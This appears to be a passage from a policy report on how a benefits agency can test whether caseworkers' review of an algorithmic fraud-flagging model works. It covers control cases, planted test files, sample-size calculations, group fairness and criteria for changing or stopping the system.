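Stakes may also affect how readily reviewers suspect an error more than how well they detect one. In experiments reported in *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026), participants reviewed a company's pay-rise decisions and picked out those that might be biased. They were much readier to suspect bias when the company had refused someone a rise than when it had granted one, but their ability to detect it differed only slightly. If caseworkers are similar, reminding them how much a wrongful refusal hurts a family might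 lead them to clear more flags, including true ones, without making them better at recognising the false ones.

### Comparing flagged files with control cases

An agency also needs to know whether the flags are worth reviewing. It can find out by comparing flagged files with control cases, provided that staff search both equally hard.

For simplicity, suppose now that reviewers find every real error and that the control cases are a random sample of all claims, 3% of which are wrong. Each check of a correct claim still has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging it as an error.

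| | Flagged files | Control cases | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings, with 20 checks on flagged files and five on controls | 44% | 12% | 3.5 |
| Findings, with five checks on both | 24% | 12% | 1.9 |
| Claims that are really wrong | 16% | 3% | 5.2 |

With unequal searches, the model looks 3.5 times better than chance. That is closer to the true ratio than 1.9, but only because two distortions partly cancel out. The extra checks on flagged files inflate the ratio, while spurious findings in both groups reduce it. Unequal searches can make even random flags appear to work, when equal searches would correctly give them a ratio of about 1.

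Searching flagged files and control cases equally does not remove spurious findings. With five checks on every file, spurious findings raise the rate from 16% to about 24% for flagged files and from 3% to about 12% for control cases, so the ratio between the two rates falls from about 5 to about 2. For the same reason, if reviewers sometimes refuse honest requests, the ratio of 2.9 that DWP reports for its advances model may understate how well the model selects fraudulent ones.

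An agency that knew how often its staff made a finding on a correct claim could correct for this. Call that rate f. If staff find every real error,

share of claims really wrong = (share with a finding − f) / (1 − f).

Here f is 9.6%, and the formula gives the true figures of 16% and 3%. But the corrected ratio is very sensitive to mistakes in f. An agency that estimated f at 11% would calculate a ratio of almost 10.

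Reporting the difference between the two rates is much less misleading than reporting only the ratio. With five checks on both groups, findings are 11 percentage points more common in flagged files, and the true difference in errors is 13 points.

### Why experience may not settle the question

*Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (de Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) proves that managers may never learn from experience whether a model is any good if they see outcomes only for the cases they act on.

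Their example is a doctor supervising a machine that recommends biopsies. The doctor doesn't know whether the machine's judgement is better than the doctor's own. After a biopsy, the doctor finds out whether the machine was right, and trusts it more if it was and less if it wasn't. If the doctor decides against a biopsy, nobody learns whether the machine was right, so the doctor's trust stays the same.

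This would cause trouble at the invented agency. Suppose a manager thinks the agency is equally likely to have its actual model, which flags 60% of wrong claims and 10% of correct ones, or a worse model, which flags 50% of wrong claims and 15% of correct ones. Each true flag should then multiply the odds in favour of the actual model by 1.2 (60 divided by 50), and each false flag should multiply them by 0.67 (10 divided by 15). But the actual model produces about five false flags for every true one, so after six typical flags the manager would think the odds were about six to one that the agency had the worse model.

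The manager's assessment leaves out the correct claims that the model did not flag. The model flagged 1,150 claims, whereas the worse model would have flagged about 1,600, but this advantage is easy to overlook because nobody opens the unflagged files.

When trust falls far enough, the decision-maker in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model goes back to relying on their own judgement and acts on some cases that the machine would have left alone. These cases reveal more of the machine's strengths, so trust recovers. If the machine is better and the condition is rare enough, this cycle repeats forever. If the machine is worse and the condition is common, the decision-maker may become permanently convinced that it is better, because most of its recommendations turn out to be right and the cases it misses stay hidden.

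ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans* concludes that frequent overrides need not come from a dislike of machines. This is a mathematical result, not an observation of real managers, and it assumes that acting on a case reveals the truth about it. A biopsy usually does, but a benefit investigation may not, because a mistaken finding makes the model's flag look correct. Agencies also tend not to learn the truth about files the model didn't flag. They can fill much of this gap by regularly opening some of those files, as long as staff examine them accurately. Lenders have the opposite gap, since the applicants they refuse leave no repayment record.

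### A test of the reviewers

Control cases are a better test of the model than of the people reviewing its decisions. An agency can test its reviewers by planting files with known answers among their ordinary work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends regularly measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch, including when they work without the AI.

Testing fraud reviewers requires two kinds of planted file. Incorrect claims, perhaps adapted from closed cases in which the claimant admitted the error, show how many errors staff miss. Correct claims that have been flagged and contain a suspicious but innocent detail show whether staff can clear people. One such claim might include the monthly £150 and an old bank statement that explains it.

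The agency can also use planted files to test for over-search, as suggested earlier, by telling only a random half of its staff that a model flagged the file.

Staff should know that some files are tests, but not which ones, and the system must prevent decisions on test files from affecting real claimants. Planting too many wrong claims could distort the results, because reviewers who keep seeing planted fraud may become more suspicious of everybody. Jakob and colleagues note that people's beliefs about how common something is affect how readily they report it. Planted files also can't test phone calls to claimants unless somebody plays the claimant.

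For real files, the agency can have a second person review a random sample without knowing whether the model flagged each file or what the first reviewer decided. The sample should include cases in which the first reviewer agreed with the model. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing such agreements to detect rubber-stamping. The second reviewer also needs better evidence than the first, for example from a conversation with the claimant. Otherwise both reviewers might mistake the same loan repayment for rent, and their agreement would wrongly suggest that the decision was correct.

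The system can log which records staff open, in what order and for how long. If staff open an average of 15 records per flagged file and six per control case, they are searching flagged files harder, even if they say otherwise in interviews. In a blind review, such a gap would suggest that they can guess which files the model picked. A longer search isn't necessarily worse, so the logs are most useful alongside the results of the second review.

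### Results for different groups

All of these measures can differ between groups of claimants. Some of the 14 data professionals interviewed for *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (Weerts, 2026), a report for the Dutch human rights institute, wanted to test every step of the decision for unequal treatment, not just the algorithm. Reviewers can add bias of their own, as DUO's staff may have done when they chose students for home visits.

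The most direct comparison between groups is the share of false flags that staff clear in each. An agency may lack the data for this, because European privacy law restricts the use of information such as ethnic origin. Weerts suggests that Dutch public bodies could work with the national statistics office, which can use such data for research under certain conditions. Langer, Baum and Schlicker say that reviewers can't reliably detect unfairness until somebody has decided what counts as fair.

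Weerts explains that an agency can't reliably calculate a model's error rates from past investigations alone, because it doesn't know whether the people it never checked broke the rules. A random sample would help, but interviewees said organisations resist taking one. Among the reasons they gave are that inspectors may feel they are wasting their time on people who have almost certainly done nothing wrong, and that if violations are rare, the sample must be very large to find any.

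### How many files to re-examine

Suppose the agency wants to estimate the share of false flags that its staff clear. It expects about 90% and wants a margin of error of 3 percentage points, at the usual 95% confidence level. The number of false flags it needs is

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m² = 3.84 × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.03² ≈ 385,

where p is the expected share and m is the margin of error. About 84% of the agency's flags are false, so it would have to re-examine about 456 randomly chosen flagged files to get 385 false flags. At an hour each, that would occupy four caseworkers for most of a month. The formula also treats each file as independent, so the agency would need more if a few reviewers had handled most of them.

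True flags are much rarer than false ones. If the agency expects staff to wrongly clear 20% of true flags, it would need 246 of them to estimate that share within 5 percentage points. To find that many, it would have to re-examine about 1,570 flagged files, which is more than a month's worth if 1,150 arrive each month. The agency could avoid much of that work by planting claims it knows are wrong, although staff might treat planted claims differently from real ones.

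Comparing how well review works for different groups requires a large sample from each. If staff clear 90% of false flags in one group and 80% in another, the agency needs about 200 false flags from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only a few dozen cases from a small minority, it could easily miss serious discrimination.

A practical test of human review takes more resources than a checklist that asks whether reviewers have had training and can override the system. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, suggest combining the two by running a practical test when the checklist doesn't give a clear answer. That may be enough for an urgency filter on messages, but a checklist cannot measure how many false accusations get through a fraud review.

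### When to change or stop the system

An agency should decide what results it will accept before it runs the test. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that organisations that don't do this can later defend almost any form of oversight as the best possible.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Flagged files contain no more errors than control cases | Stop using the model to select cases |
| Staff find more faults in the same file when they know a model flagged it | Hide the flag during the first assessment and fix the number of checks |
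| Staff uphold many planted false flags | Suspend refusals based on flagged files until staff pass a new test |
| Many findings fail re-examination | Ask claimants before changing payments, and reopen earlier findings |
| Staff clear fewer false flags in one group | Suspend penalties for that group, review past cases and find the cause |

Schlicker and colleagues, who tested doctors with the failing heart-sound AI, propose two standards for successful oversight. People using the AI should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than people without it. The first standard is too easy for the invented agency to meet, because refusing every flagged claim would be wrong 84% of the time, so the second is more demanding. If reviewers judge the same files less accurately when they see the flag, the agency should stop showing it to them, even if the model is still useful for choosing which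 files to open.

Besides accuracy, review can be judged by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, the standard Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) use for oversight in *Keeping an Eye on AI*. They also distinguish correcting a single output from repairing the system that produced it. Reviewers who keep clearing the same sort of claimant prevent wrongful refusals, but someone still needs to stop the model from flagging those people.

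An agency could turn this into a limit on harm, such as no more than one spurious finding for every four wrong claims found. Five checks alone would exceed that limit, with 93 spurious findings and 144 wrong claims found, and 20 checks would exceed it by much more. The earlier arrangement, in which staff talk to the claimant after any finding, would meet it, with 19 spurious findings and 137 wrong claims found. If no affordable form of review could meet the limit, the agency should stop using flags to investigate people and apply the same test to whatever replaces the model, including caseworkers choosing files by hand.
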